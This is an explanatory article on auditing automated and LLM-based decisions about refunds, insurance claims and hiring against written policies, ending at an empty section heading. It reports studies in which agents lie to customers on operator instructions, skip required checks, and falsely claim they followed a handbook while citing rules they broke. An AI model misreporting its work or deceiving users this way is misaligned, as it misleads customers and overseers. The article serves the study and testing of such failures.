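# Auditing automated decisions: whether they follow the stated rules, rest on enough evidence and leave someone answerable

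## Automated decisions and what it means to audit them

An automated decision system is software that makes or materially influences decisions about people. Such systems help decide whether a shopper gets a refund, whether an insurer pays a claim, which job applicants reach an interview, who receives a benefit and whose account a platform suspends. Older systems apply fixed rules or compute a score. Many newer ones run on a language model, a program that reads and writes text, or on a vision-language model, which also takes images or video as input. Auditing such a decision means checking it afterwards against a standard set beforehand. The auditor asks whether the decision followed the written rules, whether the evidence was enough, and who must answer for the result.

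Some of these systems act alone. AWS's *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) describes customer-service agents from Amazon's cloud business that look up an order, process a refund and update the customer's record with no human involved. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reports additions to the same product line.

Other systems leave the last step to a person but may still influence the decision. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, whose duties begin on 1 January 2027, software "materially influences" a decision when its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or classifying. The definition excludes a tool used solely to summarise or route papers for human review.

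That boundary can be hard to maintain in practice. In *eBay's New AI Return Assistant Steers INAD Claims Toward Buyer Remorse*, Morton (2026) describes a chat assistant that is replacing eBay's return form. One buyer had ordered a men's jacket, received a women's one, and chose "not as described". None of the follow-up options matched the problem, so the buyer picked the closest, which was about fit. The seller refused the return and eBay closed the case in the seller's favour. By this account, the assistant only sorted the complaint, but the sorting is probably why the buyer got no refund. Morton relies on forum posts and screenshots, which are enough to show that this can happen but not how often it does.

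### How a language model decides a case

The model receives the policy, meaning the written rules in a named version, and the case file, which contains the claim, the messages, the order data and any photographs. It returns a decision and a written reason. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) describes the standard arrangement. The organisation places its official policy in the model's prompt, the text the model receives with every case, and the model classifies each item in a single pass. When the policy changes, staff edit the prompt and don't have to retrain the model. In Badhe and Tiwari's own version, the output has a fixed format containing the decision, a brief rationale and the identifiers of the rules applied.

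Written policies are general and rarely settle when an exception overrides a prohibition, or where one category ends and the next begins. A model applying such a policy then falls back on associations from its training. Badhe and Tiwari kept the policy and the model fixed and added a short list of exceptions and clarifications, learned from a few hundred labelled examples. On three public datasets, covering hateful posts, biased posts and unfair contract terms, this raised the F1 score (which balances missed violations against false alarms, here averaged over the categories) by 4.2 to 11.1 points. Gaps in the policy therefore seem to have caused a fair share of the errors, though some of the gain may reflect the habits of the people who labelled the examples.

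Marketplace disputes come with more evidence. *CyberJurors* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 6,000 real disputes, with an average of 14 images and 0.9 videos each. In each dispute, a panel of 17 volunteer jurors had voted for the buyer or the seller. The paper's system first identifies the point in dispute, then selects the evidence most likely to bear on it and inspects each piece in turn. It compares the buyer's clues with the seller's and returns a verdict with a reason. Several simulated jurors go through these steps over several rounds, and the majority decides. In one case, the seller had a video of a vacuum cleaner charging normally before the sale, but the human jury sided with the buyer, who showed it at 2% battery with a flashing light on arrival.

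Sun and colleagues score their system by its agreement with the jurors, not with a rule. Where jurors depart from the platform's policy, a system that imitates them well will too.

The model is also only one part of the system. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) presents a design for a résumé screener in which the employer sets the job requirements, the screening rules and the permissions, which determine who may waive a requirement. The résumé counts only as evidence, so any instructions an applicant hides in it have no authority over the rules. The model assesses the résumé, the system records the assessment, and people or other software act on it. Roy and colleagues tested how often models obeyed staff who asked for an exception they had no right to grant. Clearly separating the permissions, the policy and the résumé text in the prompt could cut the rate from about 65% to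 1% without changing the models. An audit therefore has to identify the rest of the system as well as the model.

Rule engines, an older kind of software, make a useful comparison because they execute conditions that a person wrote. *E-Commerce Dispute Resolution Prediction* (Tsurel, Doron and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a common marketplace rule under which the buyer wins if tracking shows that the item has not arrived and the seller does not respond. Anyone who reads the rule knows what decided the case. But a rule engine cannot consider anything its conditions leave out. One eBay buyer complained that a bag listed as "large" was small. Deciding the case required reading the messages, and the human arbitrator found for the seller because the listing had given exact measurements.

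A credit score weighs recorded facts about a borrower according to how past borrowers with similar facts repaid, and the lender sets a cut-off. Tsurel and colleagues built the equivalent for disputes, using 72,023 eBay conversations and 937 features of the claim, the parties and their messages. Their classifier predicted the arbitrators' rulings with 89% precision and 88% recall, so roughly nine in ten of the wins it predicted were real, and it found roughly nine in ten of the actual wins. One of the features that correlated most strongly with the outcome was whether the seller had a credit card on file. A refund policy is unlikely to mention that, so a score can be accurate without following any rule.

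A language model that decides refunds looks like a rule engine from the outside because it cites rules. Internally it is closer to a learned score, since the same learned weights produce both the decision and the stated reason. Nothing in this mechanism guarantees that the cited rule determined the decision, and Roy and colleagues found that decisions and stated justifications often diverged. Some designers put fixed rules back around the model. *Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) did so and reported that exact accuracy rose from 53.8% to 61.2% overall, but the benefit depended heavily on the task.

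### What an audit is

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of compliance with predefined standards. Mökander (2023), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, similarly defines it as assessing an entity's past or present behaviour for consistency with principles laid down beforehand. Both definitions involve criteria fixed in advance, evidence, and a finding that compares the two. The criteria must be fixed in advance because an auditor who chooses the standard after seeing the decision can nearly always find one that the decision meets.

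For a refund, the criteria are the policy in force on the day and any law that applies. The evidence is the audit record, meaning the stored inputs, versions, steps, approvals and outputs from which someone can reconstruct the decision. The finding is that the decision complied, that it did not, or that the question is undecidable because the policy or the surviving record does not settle it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) rightly emphasises this last verdict. If a rule requires a manager's approval and the log has no field for approvals, nobody can check whether the rule was followed, however many events the log contains. Counting such cases as passes would reward the organisation for keeping poor logs.

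An audit's access and credibility depend on who carries it out. Internal audits are done by the organisation's own staff, who can read the logs and question the engineers. But Verma and colleagues note that outsiders tend not to regard these audits as independent, and that organisations rarely publish the results. External audits are done by regulators, audit firms, researchers or journalists. A well-known example is ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that external auditors usually see little of a system's internal processes and logs. They can often show that outcomes are skewed without being able to tell which step skewed them.

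Organisations also test systems before release and monitor them in operation, and it is easy to take either activity for an audit. Nian and colleagues separate the three by what each can see and do:

- Before release, a tester can inspect the code and the settings and run trial cases, but the real decisions do not exist yet.
- During operation, a monitor can watch a payment and block it, but only if the payment passes through the software being monitored.
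- Afterwards, an auditor can bring together records from several systems, but cannot recreate evidence that nobody kept.

The auditor in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) is in the last of these positions. It receives the finished log of an agent's actions and searches it for breaches of rules that span several steps. This work is needed even when a system tests well. A system that decides 98 of 100 trial claims correctly may still have wrongly decided the particular customer's claim being audited.

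Nian and colleagues also distinguish three words that people often use interchangeably. Auditing means reconstructing what happened and checking it. A system has auditability if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for an audit, and they set five conditions for this. Accountability is the goal, reached when an auditor can determine whether the system complied and assign responsibility if it did not. Auditability also differs from openness. If a marketplace published its whole refund policy but kept no logs, nobody could audit its refunds. Verma and colleagues observe that outsiders can evaluate even a system whose inner workings no one can explain, provided that the documents and logs are available.

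*Auditable Agents* argues that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which is nearly true by definition given how the paper defines accountability. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* uses a broader definition that requires identifiable actors, some way to question them and the possibility of consequences, as well as records. Under this definition, complete logs are not enough, because there may be no one who has to answer to the customer. Logs may not always be necessary either. A legislature could make the marketplace pay for every unsupported charge, whether or not anyone can reconstruct how the charge arose. The customer would get the money back, but probably no explanation, and the marketplace would still not know what to fix.

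### Roots in consumer protection

People wanted to be able to check decisions about themselves long before language models existed. In the United States, this demand became law in consumer credit, where lenders relied on files that private bureaus compiled and borrowers seldom saw. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 required a lender who refused someone because of such a file to say so and name the bureau, and it let the person dispute errors in the file. A 1976 amendment to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 added a right to the specific reasons for a refusal. Together, these laws gave the refused person a reason to compare with the facts, data to correct and the name of an organisation to pursue, but apart from the 1974 act's ban on discrimination, they did not restrict whom lenders could refuse.

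Colorado's new law extends the same approach to other adverse decisions, meaning decisions that deny, end or worsen something for someone. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026 to replace a broader 2024 act, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). It provides for notice, correction of inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, meaningful human review by a trained person who looks at the evidence and has the authority to change the decision. The law covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, but its list does not include ordinary shop refunds.

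The general ban on unfair or deceptive practices does cover refunds. Congress added it to the Federal Trade Commission Act in 1938, and the states have their own versions. Roughly, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, and unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. A marketplace that advertises one refund policy while its software applies another therefore runs a legal risk, even where no statute mentions automated decisions.

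### A refund dispute

The following case is invented. A marketplace uses a refund system that a software firm built for it. The marketplace is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on people, and the software firm is the developer. The policy has five rules:

- **R1.** The buyer must claim within 48 hours of delivery.
- **R2.** A claim over $20 needs a photo of the damage.
- **R3.** The seller pays if the item was badly packed; the courier pays if it was damaged in transit.
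- **R4.** A buyer's third claim in 90 days goes to a person.
- **R5.** Every decision names the rule relied on.

A buyer reports, 30 hours after delivery, that a $60 lamp is broken. This is the buyer's first claim. The buyer's photo shows the cracked base but not the box. The seller sends a photo of the lamp as packed, and there is no photo from the courier. The system refunds the buyer and charges the seller $60. Its notice cites R1 and R2 for the refund and R3 for the charge.

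The refund is easy to check. Thirty hours is less than 48, so the claim meets R1. The lamp cost more than $20 and the photo shows the damage, so it meets R2. This is a first claim, so it does not trigger R4, and the notice names its rules as R5 requires. The refund therefore has policy consistency, meaning that the policy permits it given the facts of the case. None of the five rules makes the refund depend on how the damage happened, so it would be permitted even if the buyer had dropped the lamp. A marketplace that worries about this should amend its policy, because an auditor should not add a sixth rule after the event.

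R3, however, allows the charge only if the seller packed the lamp badly, and nothing in the file establishes that. One would expect a cracked base from thin padding, but also from a courier dropping the parcel. A photo of the box might have shown which happened, since a crushed corner would suggest damage in transit and an undamaged box with no padding would suggest poor packing, but the buyer did not take one. The seller's picture, if it counts for anything, favours the seller, although it comes from an interested party and might show a different lamp. The absence of a courier photo supports neither side.

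The charge lacks evidence sufficiency, meaning that the evidence does not meet the standard of proof, which is how probable a fact must be before a decision may rest on it. The policy sets no standard, but the evidence here would not meet even "more likely than not". The system could have refunded the buyer and abstained on the charge, either by asking for a photo of the box or by passing the question to a person. The seller may in fact have used too little padding, in which case the system charged the right party by guessing. Whether the charge complied with R3 cannot be decided from this record.

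The seller will also want to know who made the choice. The vision-language model may have described the packing photo as showing too little padding. The step that wrote the decision may have picked the seller without any such description. Or the payment software may charge the seller by default whenever the courier has sent nothing. The developer may have shipped the software with that setting, or the marketplace's staff may have switched it on. Each possibility gives a different responsibility chain, the sequence of people, organisations and software components through which the decision came about. The marketplace stored the photos, the messages and the final notice, but nothing from the steps in between. The citation of R3 does not help identify the chain, because R3 covers both the seller and the courier.

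A photo of the box would not fill this gap, because it would show only who should have paid. A complete log would show which step chose the seller to pay, though the cause of the crack would remain uncertain. With its current files, the marketplace can return the seller's $60, but it cannot tell which component needs repair or whether its own staff or the developer should repair it.

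## What it means for a decision to follow a written rule

A written policy permits some decisions and forbids others, depending on the facts of the case. Let P be a named version of the policy, F the facts, and D(P, F) the set of decisions that P permits given F. A decision d has policy consistency when it belongs to D(P, F).

For the lamp, this set contains a refund. It may also contain a refusal, because R1 and R2 set conditions that a buyer must meet, but none of the five rules expressly obliges the marketplace to pay once the buyer has met them. Most readers would take a refund policy as a promise to pay, which leaves the refund as the only member of the set. Still, an auditor should check whether the policy would have permitted the opposite decision as well as the one made.

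An auditor rarely knows P and F completely. The policy's wording may have several reasonable readings, and the record may fit several versions of events, so there are three possible verdicts. A decision complies if the policy permits it under every combination of reasonable reading and version of events that fits the record. It violates the policy if the policy forbids it under all of these combinations. If the policy permits it under some and forbids it under others, the verdict is undecidable. The $60 charge to the seller is undecidable because the photos fit both thin padding and a dropped parcel. The standard of proof determines how improbable a version of events must be before the auditor may ignore it.

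Automated tests can use a similar scheme. In *EnvOS*, a framework for testing software agents (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026), each preliminary check returns one of three results: "pass", "violation" or, if it could not be assessed, "monitor error".

F means the facts of the case, including any the model did not see. R4 sends a buyer's third claim in 90 days to a person. If the marketplace leaves the claim history out of the prompt, a model may refund a third claim with no sign that anything is wrong. The refund still violates R4, though the fault lies with whoever assembled the prompt. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that five models committed violations in 90–98% of risky test cases of this sort. The benchmark targets this situation, so the rate does not measure how often such facts are missing in practice.

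### Accuracy, fairness and lawfulness

Accuracy measures how often decisions match reference answers, such as an arbitrator's rulings or a jury's votes. It is equivalent to policy consistency only if the reference answers came from the policy and the policy permits a single answer in each case. If the policy permits two answers and the reference includes only one, a decision that gives the other is counted as an error even though it follows the policy.

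Fairness concerns how a policy distributes benefits and burdens. A 48-hour limit is harder on a buyer who depends on a carer to open parcels than on one who works at home, even if the system enforces it perfectly. The policy may also be unlawful. If a statute gives buyers longer to report a defect, refusing a claim at hour 60 breaks the law even though it complies with R1.

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) describes a case in which a customer wants a refund that the company's refund policy does not allow. The operator has told the agent never to reveal a refusal and to say instead that the request is with Finance, although nobody has sent it there. Withholding the refund follows the policy and sending the message follows the operator's instructions, but the message is a lie. The benchmark marks such a reply as wrong, which seems right, but an audit that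 checked only whether the agent followed the rules would pass both the refusal and the message. The auditor therefore needs to make a separate finding on whether the organisation had any right to make the rule.

### Correct results without the required check

Suppose an airline lets customers cancel within 24 hours of booking. A customer claims to have booked this morning, and the agent (a language model that can act through other software) cancels without opening the booking. If the customer told the truth, the policy permits the cancellation, and a test that checks only the final state of the database will count it as a success. Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) call this a latent failure in *Near-Miss*. An agent that doesn't check the booking time would also cancel for a customer who lied about it.

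Their method for finding such failures uses ToolGuard, an earlier tool that turns a written policy into short programs called guards, each of which checks one action that changes a record. For every such action in a finished log, the method runs the matching guard and notes what information the guard has to look up. It then searches the earlier part of the log for that look-up or another that returns the same information, such as a list of all the customer's bookings instead of the single booking. If the search finds nothing, the agent acted without knowing whether the policy allowed the action.

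Rabinovich and colleagues ran six models on 50 simulated airline requests, four times each. Among the runs that changed a record, between 8% and 17% had a latent failure, meaning that they reached the correct final state without a necessary look-up. The most common omission was moving a customer to a new flight without checking that the flight was available. Models that openly broke the policy more often were not clearly more likely to have latent failures, so both rates need to be measured. The detector's results also need checking, because their accuracy depended on which model wrote the search code. Compared with about 400 runs that one author labelled by hand, every failure flagged by one model's code was real, but fewer than half of those flagged by another's were.

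It is debatable whether a latent failure always breaks the policy. R1 sets a time limit but no method for establishing the time of delivery, so a system that accepted the buyer's claim of 30 hours without checking it would have given a permitted refund and broken no express rule. If the marketplace had also written "check the courier's tracking before paying", the refund would still be a permitted outcome, but the system would have violated the procedure. An audit should report outcome and procedure separately. Even without an express rule, the failure to check is a fault in the system, because the refund's correctness depended on the buyer's honesty.

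Newer models can also make the right decision without following the required procedure. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 132 customer-service cases in which a conversation counts as complete only if the decision, look-ups, actions and ending all match the policy. In the main comparison, 12 of the 14 models made the right decision in 91–97% of conversations, but completion rates across all 14 ranged from 23% to 94%. In 3,564 failures, the decision was right but a look-up was missing or late, or an action didn't match the policy. In 67% of these, the agent never made a required look-up, and in 27% it made the look-up only after deciding, too late to serve as a check.

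Most of the skipped look-ups could not have changed the answer. Agents tended not to look up the customer's membership level but seldom skipped the identity check. A strict procedural audit counts both omissions as violations, though only a missing identity check could send money to a stranger. In a more extreme example, *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs with a perfect outcome score and found that in 449 of 723 recorded violations, the agent had written to the user and called a tool in the same message. Its instructions forbade this, but the customer would hardly notice. A count of procedural violations is therefore of little use unless the auditor also reports which rules the agent broke.

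An agent can carry out the check a rule requires and still break the rule. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) describes a run in which a rule required the finance controller's approval. The agent looked up who had approved, found a junior analyst's user number, mistook it for the controller's and went ahead. In nearly every failed run in that benchmark, the agent also ended by confidently stating that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had violated. An auditor therefore has to work from the log of actions and give the agent's report very little weight.

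Checking each step separately is also not enough. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows in which every step passes its own check but the workflow as a whole violates the policy. Suppose a buyer claims $18 for a cracked mug. An early check requires no photo because the claim is under $20. A later step adds $6 for postage, and the system pays $24. If postage counts towards the claim, the payment violates R2, even though the photo check was correct when it ran. Running that check after the last step that can change the amount would fix this.

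### Vague terms, discretion, conflicts and unstated exceptions

R3 makes the seller pay if the item was "badly packed", but the policy does not define the phrase. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described such terms as having a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of doubtful cases. His example was a rule banning vehicles from a park, which plainly covers a car and may or may not cover roller skates. A glass lamp loose in an unpadded box is badly packed on any reading. A lamp in one layer of bubble wrap is a doubtful case, and even a perfect photo would not settle it. A vague term therefore undermines only the audits of borderline cases. The marketplace can reduce the number of these cases by requiring, say, five centimetres of padding, though this would produce some silly results for small, sturdy objects.

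Words of discretion, such as "may", can allow more than one decision. Suppose the policy added that the marketplace may waive the 48-hour limit for a first claim. For a first claim at hour 60, D(P, F) would contain both a refund and a refusal, and either would comply. The verdict would still be decidable, because the wording and the facts are clear.

A policy that allows waivers may still limit who can grant them and on what grounds, and a waiver outside those limits is a violation. The record also has to show that someone used this discretion. Roy and colleagues point out that an applicant can be shortlisted either because they meet a job requirement or because someone with authority waived it. If the record does not show which happened, a reviewer cannot tell whether the applicant was qualified, someone made a permitted exception, or the system erred.

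Rules can also conflict. For example, a further rule might have the system refund claims below $20 immediately. If a buyer's third claim in 90 days is for $12, R4 sends it to a person, but the new rule has the system pay it. Lawyers have conventions for such conflicts, for instance that the more specific rule prevails over the more general one and the later over the earlier. Specificity doesn't help here, because one rule is narrower about the buyer's history and the other about the amount. Unless the marketplace has ranked its rules or adopted a convention in advance, the verdict is undecidable.

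A model still produces an answer when two instructions conflict and nothing ranks one above the other. In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, Pandey (2026) wrote 52 scenarios of this kind, in which a user's saved preference contradicts a developer's standing procedure. Over 1,383 runs, the three models tested did not consistently favor either source. When the sources disagreed about a fact or about the steps to follow, all three models followed the procedure more often if it was placed nearer the task in the prompt. When they disagreed about output format, the same change had the opposite effect. Even when told explicitly that the procedure takes precedence, the two stronger models disobeyed it in 3–10% of runs. In 89% of all runs, the agent did not mention the conflict.

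Pandey's conflicts are between two sources rather than two clauses of one policy, but the model receives both kinds as text in a prompt. If a marketplace leaves a conflict between its rules unresolved, the order in which someone pasted them may therefore determine the outcome of claims. The buyer would probably never hear that another rule supported the opposite decision.

Unstated exceptions are harder. Suppose tracking shows a parcel as delivered, but a neighbour kept it for three days while the buyer was in hospital. Under R1 the claim is late, and the policy has no exception for illness. Courts have sometimes added an unwritten exception in comparable cases. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), New York's highest court refused to let a man inherit from the grandfather he had murdered, although the statute on wills made no exception for murderers.

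An auditor has less freedom than a court to interpret a rule. If a reasonable reader could take "delivery" to mean delivery into the buyer's hands, the wording is ambiguous and the auditor cannot tell from it whether the refusal complies. If nothing in the policy's wording can be read as allowing the exception, the refusal complies, and the auditor should report the missing exception as a defect in the policy. This approach sometimes gives the rule a meaning its writers would reject, but the auditor must keep to criteria set beforehand, and the marketplace can promptly add a sentence about illness.

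### When the rule changes during a case

A policy may change before a case is decided. Suppose the marketplace had cut the limit in R1 from 48 hours to 24 after the lamp arrived but before the buyer complained at hour 30. The refund would comply with the old version but violate the new one. The five rules do not specify which version applies, so the verdict would be undecidable. Adding one sentence to the policy would prevent this, for example that each claim falls under the version in force on the day of delivery.

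Even when the instructions make clear which version of a rule applies, a model may apply the wrong one. In the insurance experiment by Kadu and colleagues, an agent had to approve a claim under the policy in force at the time of approval. The correct amount was either the claim minus the deductible or the current limit, whichever was smaller. For a claim of $1,200 with a deductible of $200 and a limit of $900, the agent should approve $900, or $700 if the limit drops to $700 before approval.

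The agent first opened the page showing the limit. The test software then changed the limit without announcing it, but the agent could still reopen the page. Each model handled the same ten invented claims under two conditions. In one, the screen showed nothing further before approval. In the other, it showed the current policy again, but not the amount to approve.

| Model | Correct with no further display | Correct with the current policy shown again |
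|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

When nothing prompted it, Sonnet applied the superseded limit in nine of its ten claims and went back to the policy page in one. Opus went back to the page in all ten. With ten claims per condition, the results are only suggestive. Sonnet's improvement was significant in Kadu and colleagues' preregistered test (p = 0.008), but not after they corrected for all twelve tests in the paper (p = 0.078). Gemini ran through a different interface, so the table is not a ranking of the models.

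Opus did much worse on a second task, booking a clinic appointment whose location changed midway. It succeeded in none of 16 cases unaided, in 2 with a reminder and a link to the record, and in 15 when the screen displayed the new location. The clinic instructions, unlike the insurance ones, did not refer to the version in force, which may be why Opus checked again in the insurance task but not in this one. Deployers can apply this result by showing the model the current rule just before it decides, since a reminder to check may not be enough. An auditor needs the time of the decision and every version of the policy. If the log holds only today's version, a decision that used an outdated limit would look like an arithmetic mistake.

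### Deciding like cases alike

People also call a system consistent when it decides like cases the same way. Two cases are alike if they share every fact the policy makes relevant. For the lamp, these facts include the timing, the price, the photo and the earlier claims, but not the buyer's name or tone.

Decisions can be consistent with the policy and still treat similar cases differently. If the marketplace may waive the time limit for first claims, it can waive it for one buyer at hour 60 and hold another to it, and both decisions comply. The refused buyer can fairly complain that the decision was arbitrary, but not that it broke a rule, unless the policy or the law separately requires equal treatment. Treating cases alike can also violate the policy, as when Sonnet applied the same outdated limit in nine of ten insurance claims.

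When a policy permits only one decision on a given set of facts, complying with it means deciding cases with the same facts the same way. If the system refunds one buyer and refuses another on the same facts, at least one of those decisions violates the policy. An auditor can establish this without working out which decision was wrong or what the correct answer was, and can do it for thousands of cases with little effort.

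One measure of inconsistent treatment is the flip rate, the share of cases in which a decision changes when the tester alters something irrelevant, such as a name, the order of the documents or the phrasing of a request. A model may also give different answers to identical requests, so the tester should first measure how often decisions change when the input stays the same.

Another measure, written pass^k, is the chance that k runs of the same case all succeed. If each run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, pass^k equals pᵏ. A system that is right 90% of the time then has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. Developers often quote pass@k instead, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which for the same system and eight runs is almost exactly 1. Pass@k is useful to a programmer who can run the system repeatedly and keep whatever works, but not to a buyer who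 gets only one decision.

Real failures tend to cluster in particular cases, so the simple formula underestimates pass^k. A system that always gets nine disputes in ten right and always gets the tenth wrong has both an average and a pass^8 of 0.9. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) ran a GPT 5.4 agent four times on each of 50 simulated airline tasks. The agent succeeded in 64% of runs. If runs were independent, pass^4 would be 0.17, but it was 0.46. Clustering helps an auditor, because a failure that recurs on the same kind of case is easier to find and to trace to a rule.

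Since pass^k counts only successes, it mixes correctness with repeatability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate the two by giving each task a score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. Their hypothetical example is an airline agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts. It would score 0.04, close to the 0 for an agent that succeeds half the time.

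Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times and also tried five paraphrases of each instruction. Repeated runs diverged even when they switched off the randomness in word choice, which they did wherever the model allowed it. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but outcome consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models handled simulated software faults well but gave different results when the request was reworded. Stronger models have appeared since, so these levels of accuracy and consistency may be out of date, but the results are still a good reason not to infer repeatability from accuracy.

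### Résumés: qualifications, order and names

Roy and colleagues tested both notions of consistency in hiring in a November 2026 audit. They wrote a synthetic résumé for each of 14 job descriptions, containing exactly the required qualifications. They then made 14 variants of each résumé by removing one to three required qualifications or adding one to three preferred ones, which gave 210 résumés in all. Four models with publicly available weights judged every résumé 20 times. The researchers prompted the models sometimes for a decision to shortlist or reject, and sometimes for a score or a comparison between applicants.

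A required qualification is relevant to the decision, so removing one should change the judgment. The table shows the share of the 14 jobs in which removing three required qualifications lowered the average score or made the model shortlist the applicant less often.

| Model | Score from 0 to 100 fell | Shortlisting became rarer |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 93% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 86% |
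| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 100% | 14% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 79% |

The models generally gave lower scores when a required qualification was removed, but often shortlisted the applicant anyway. For a software engineering job, MiniMax's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, yet it still shortlisted the applicant every time. If "required" means that an applicant without the qualification cannot proceed, those decisions consistently broke the rule. If it means only that the qualification counts heavily, they may have complied. As Roy and colleagues note, when an employer doesn't specify which meaning applies, the model determines how much the requirement counts.

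The order in which applicants appeared had a large effect on the models' choices, though it is irrelevant under any sensible policy. When comparing two résumés, Nemotron chose the stronger one 58% more often if it came second than if it came first, and DeepSeek did so 45% more often. Both models chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. A ranking of four applicants also favoured whoever was listed last. An employer using such comparisons should run each one in both orders and treat the result as no decision if the choice changes.

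In the audit, scores under Indian surnames associated with constitutionally protected castes and tribes showed no statistically significant difference from scores under other surnames. The paper's introduction therefore reports little or no name bias in any model. But the appendix reports that with first names associated with American racial and ethnic groups, Nemotron showed 29 significant differences between groups, while the other three models showed none. For the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé, Nemotron's median score was 78 under Hispanic male names and 85 under South Asian female names.

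Individual scores could differ even where group averages did not. GPT-OSS gave one weakened résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. The score that best separated its acceptances from its rejections was 73, so the surname could have decided the outcome. Roy and colleagues picked out such pairs afterwards. The differences ran in both directions, so they can cancel out in a group average. A test for group bias would miss them, even though the applicant who got 55 was disadvantaged for an irrelevant reason.

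### The same request from different customers

A refund policy normally makes a customer's manner irrelevant too. Deng and colleagues had a language model play eight kinds of customer, plus a neutral one, in each of their 132 customer-service cases. GPT-6 Astra completed 94.7% of the cases when the customer doubted their own memory and 72.0% when the customer wanted reasons for the outcome, one of the widest gaps in the study. Across the 14 models in the main comparison, completion averaged about 7.5 percentage points lower with customers who wanted reasons than with the neutral customer, and 7.2 points lower with those who gave up early. Four of the other six types changed the average by less than 2 points.

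The decisions themselves varied much less. Agents decided wrongly in 8.3% of conversations with the neutral customer and in 7.7–11.5% with the others. The main change was in how conversations ended. When a customer asked after an approval why the problem had occurred, the agent often could not say and offered to pass the case to a manager, which the policy did not provide for. In approved cases of this type, 31% of conversations with the reason-seeking customer ended in such a hand-off, against 4% with the neutral one. The question had no bearing on what the customer was owed, so this is a clear failure to treat like cases alike.

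The customers who gave up early are a more doubtful example. In 34 cases, the policy required the agent to take a callback number and notify a manager after a refusal. These customers tended to say "never mind" before the agent had done so, and completion fell from 72% to 48%. The benchmark counts every such ending as a failure, but a customer who says "never mind" may have withdrawn the request. A withdrawn request should count as the same kind of failure only if the policy requires these steps whether or not the customer withdraws.

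## Methods for checking decisions against written rules

An auditor can compare one lamp refund with the policy by hand, but a marketplace that decides thousands of claims a week needs software to do most of the checking. The software can run the rules as code, check the order of events with formal logic, or have a language model read the case or a short record of it. The marketplace can also build the check into its refund system, so that it runs before any refund is paid. With each method, a person or a program still has to interpret the policy's words, and the auditor needs to know at which step that happened.

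### Rules as executable conditions

The most direct method is to write each rule as a condition that a computer can evaluate. R1 to R4 become expressions over named fields of the case file:

| Rule | Condition | Values for the lamp | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | `reported_at − delivered_at ≤ 48 h` | 30 h | true |
| R2 | `claim_value ≤ 20 or damage_photo` | $60, photo present | true |
| R3, seller | `payer ≠ seller or badly_packed` | seller, packing unknown | unknown |
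| R3, courier | `payer ≠ courier or damaged_in_transit` | seller | true |
| R4 | `claims_in_90_days < 3 or decided_by = person` | 1 claim | true |

The program needs "unknown" as a third value because ordinary code often treats an empty field as "false", which here would turn a missing photo of the box into a violation by the marketplace. In three-valued logic, "A or B" is true if either part is true, false if both are false, and otherwise unknown. A $15 claim therefore meets R2 even if nobody knows whether the buyer sent a photo. For a $60 claim with the same gap, the result is "unknown", which means the auditor can't decide whether the claim meets R2.

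If the fields are right, this check is exact and takes little computing time, so the auditor can run it on every claim instead of a sample. The hard part is translating the written rules into code. R4 mentions only a buyer's third claim. If a programmer writes `= 3`, the system will decide the fourth claim by itself. Writing `≥ 3` probably matches what the marketplace meant, but it still settles a question the policy left open. The programmer also has to decide whether a withdrawn claim counts. Few people at the marketplace will ever read the code that contains these choices.

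Some fields are hard to fill. Software can confirm that the buyer attached an image, but a person or a vision-language model has to determine whether it shows the damage. Translating R3 turns its vague phrase into the variable `badly_packed`, but no order database has a field for that, so someone still has to decide its value.

R3 also has a gap. It names one payer for bad packing and another for damage in transit, but none for damage of unknown cause. Payment software has to charge someone, so it needs a branch for this case. If the programmer writes "otherwise charge the seller", the software contains a rule that the marketplace never adopted. The lamp's seller may have been charged this way. An auditor who translates the policy independently will notice the extra branch at the first claim with an unknown cause, but one who reuses the developer's code will reproduce the default and approve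 the charge.

A language model can also translate the rules into a program, as in ToolGuard, the tool used in the search for latent failures. Whether a person or a model writes the program, the policy's owner should first decide a few boundary cases by hand, such as a claim at exactly hour 48 or a buyer's fourth claim, and then compare those answers with the program's.

### Rules about order

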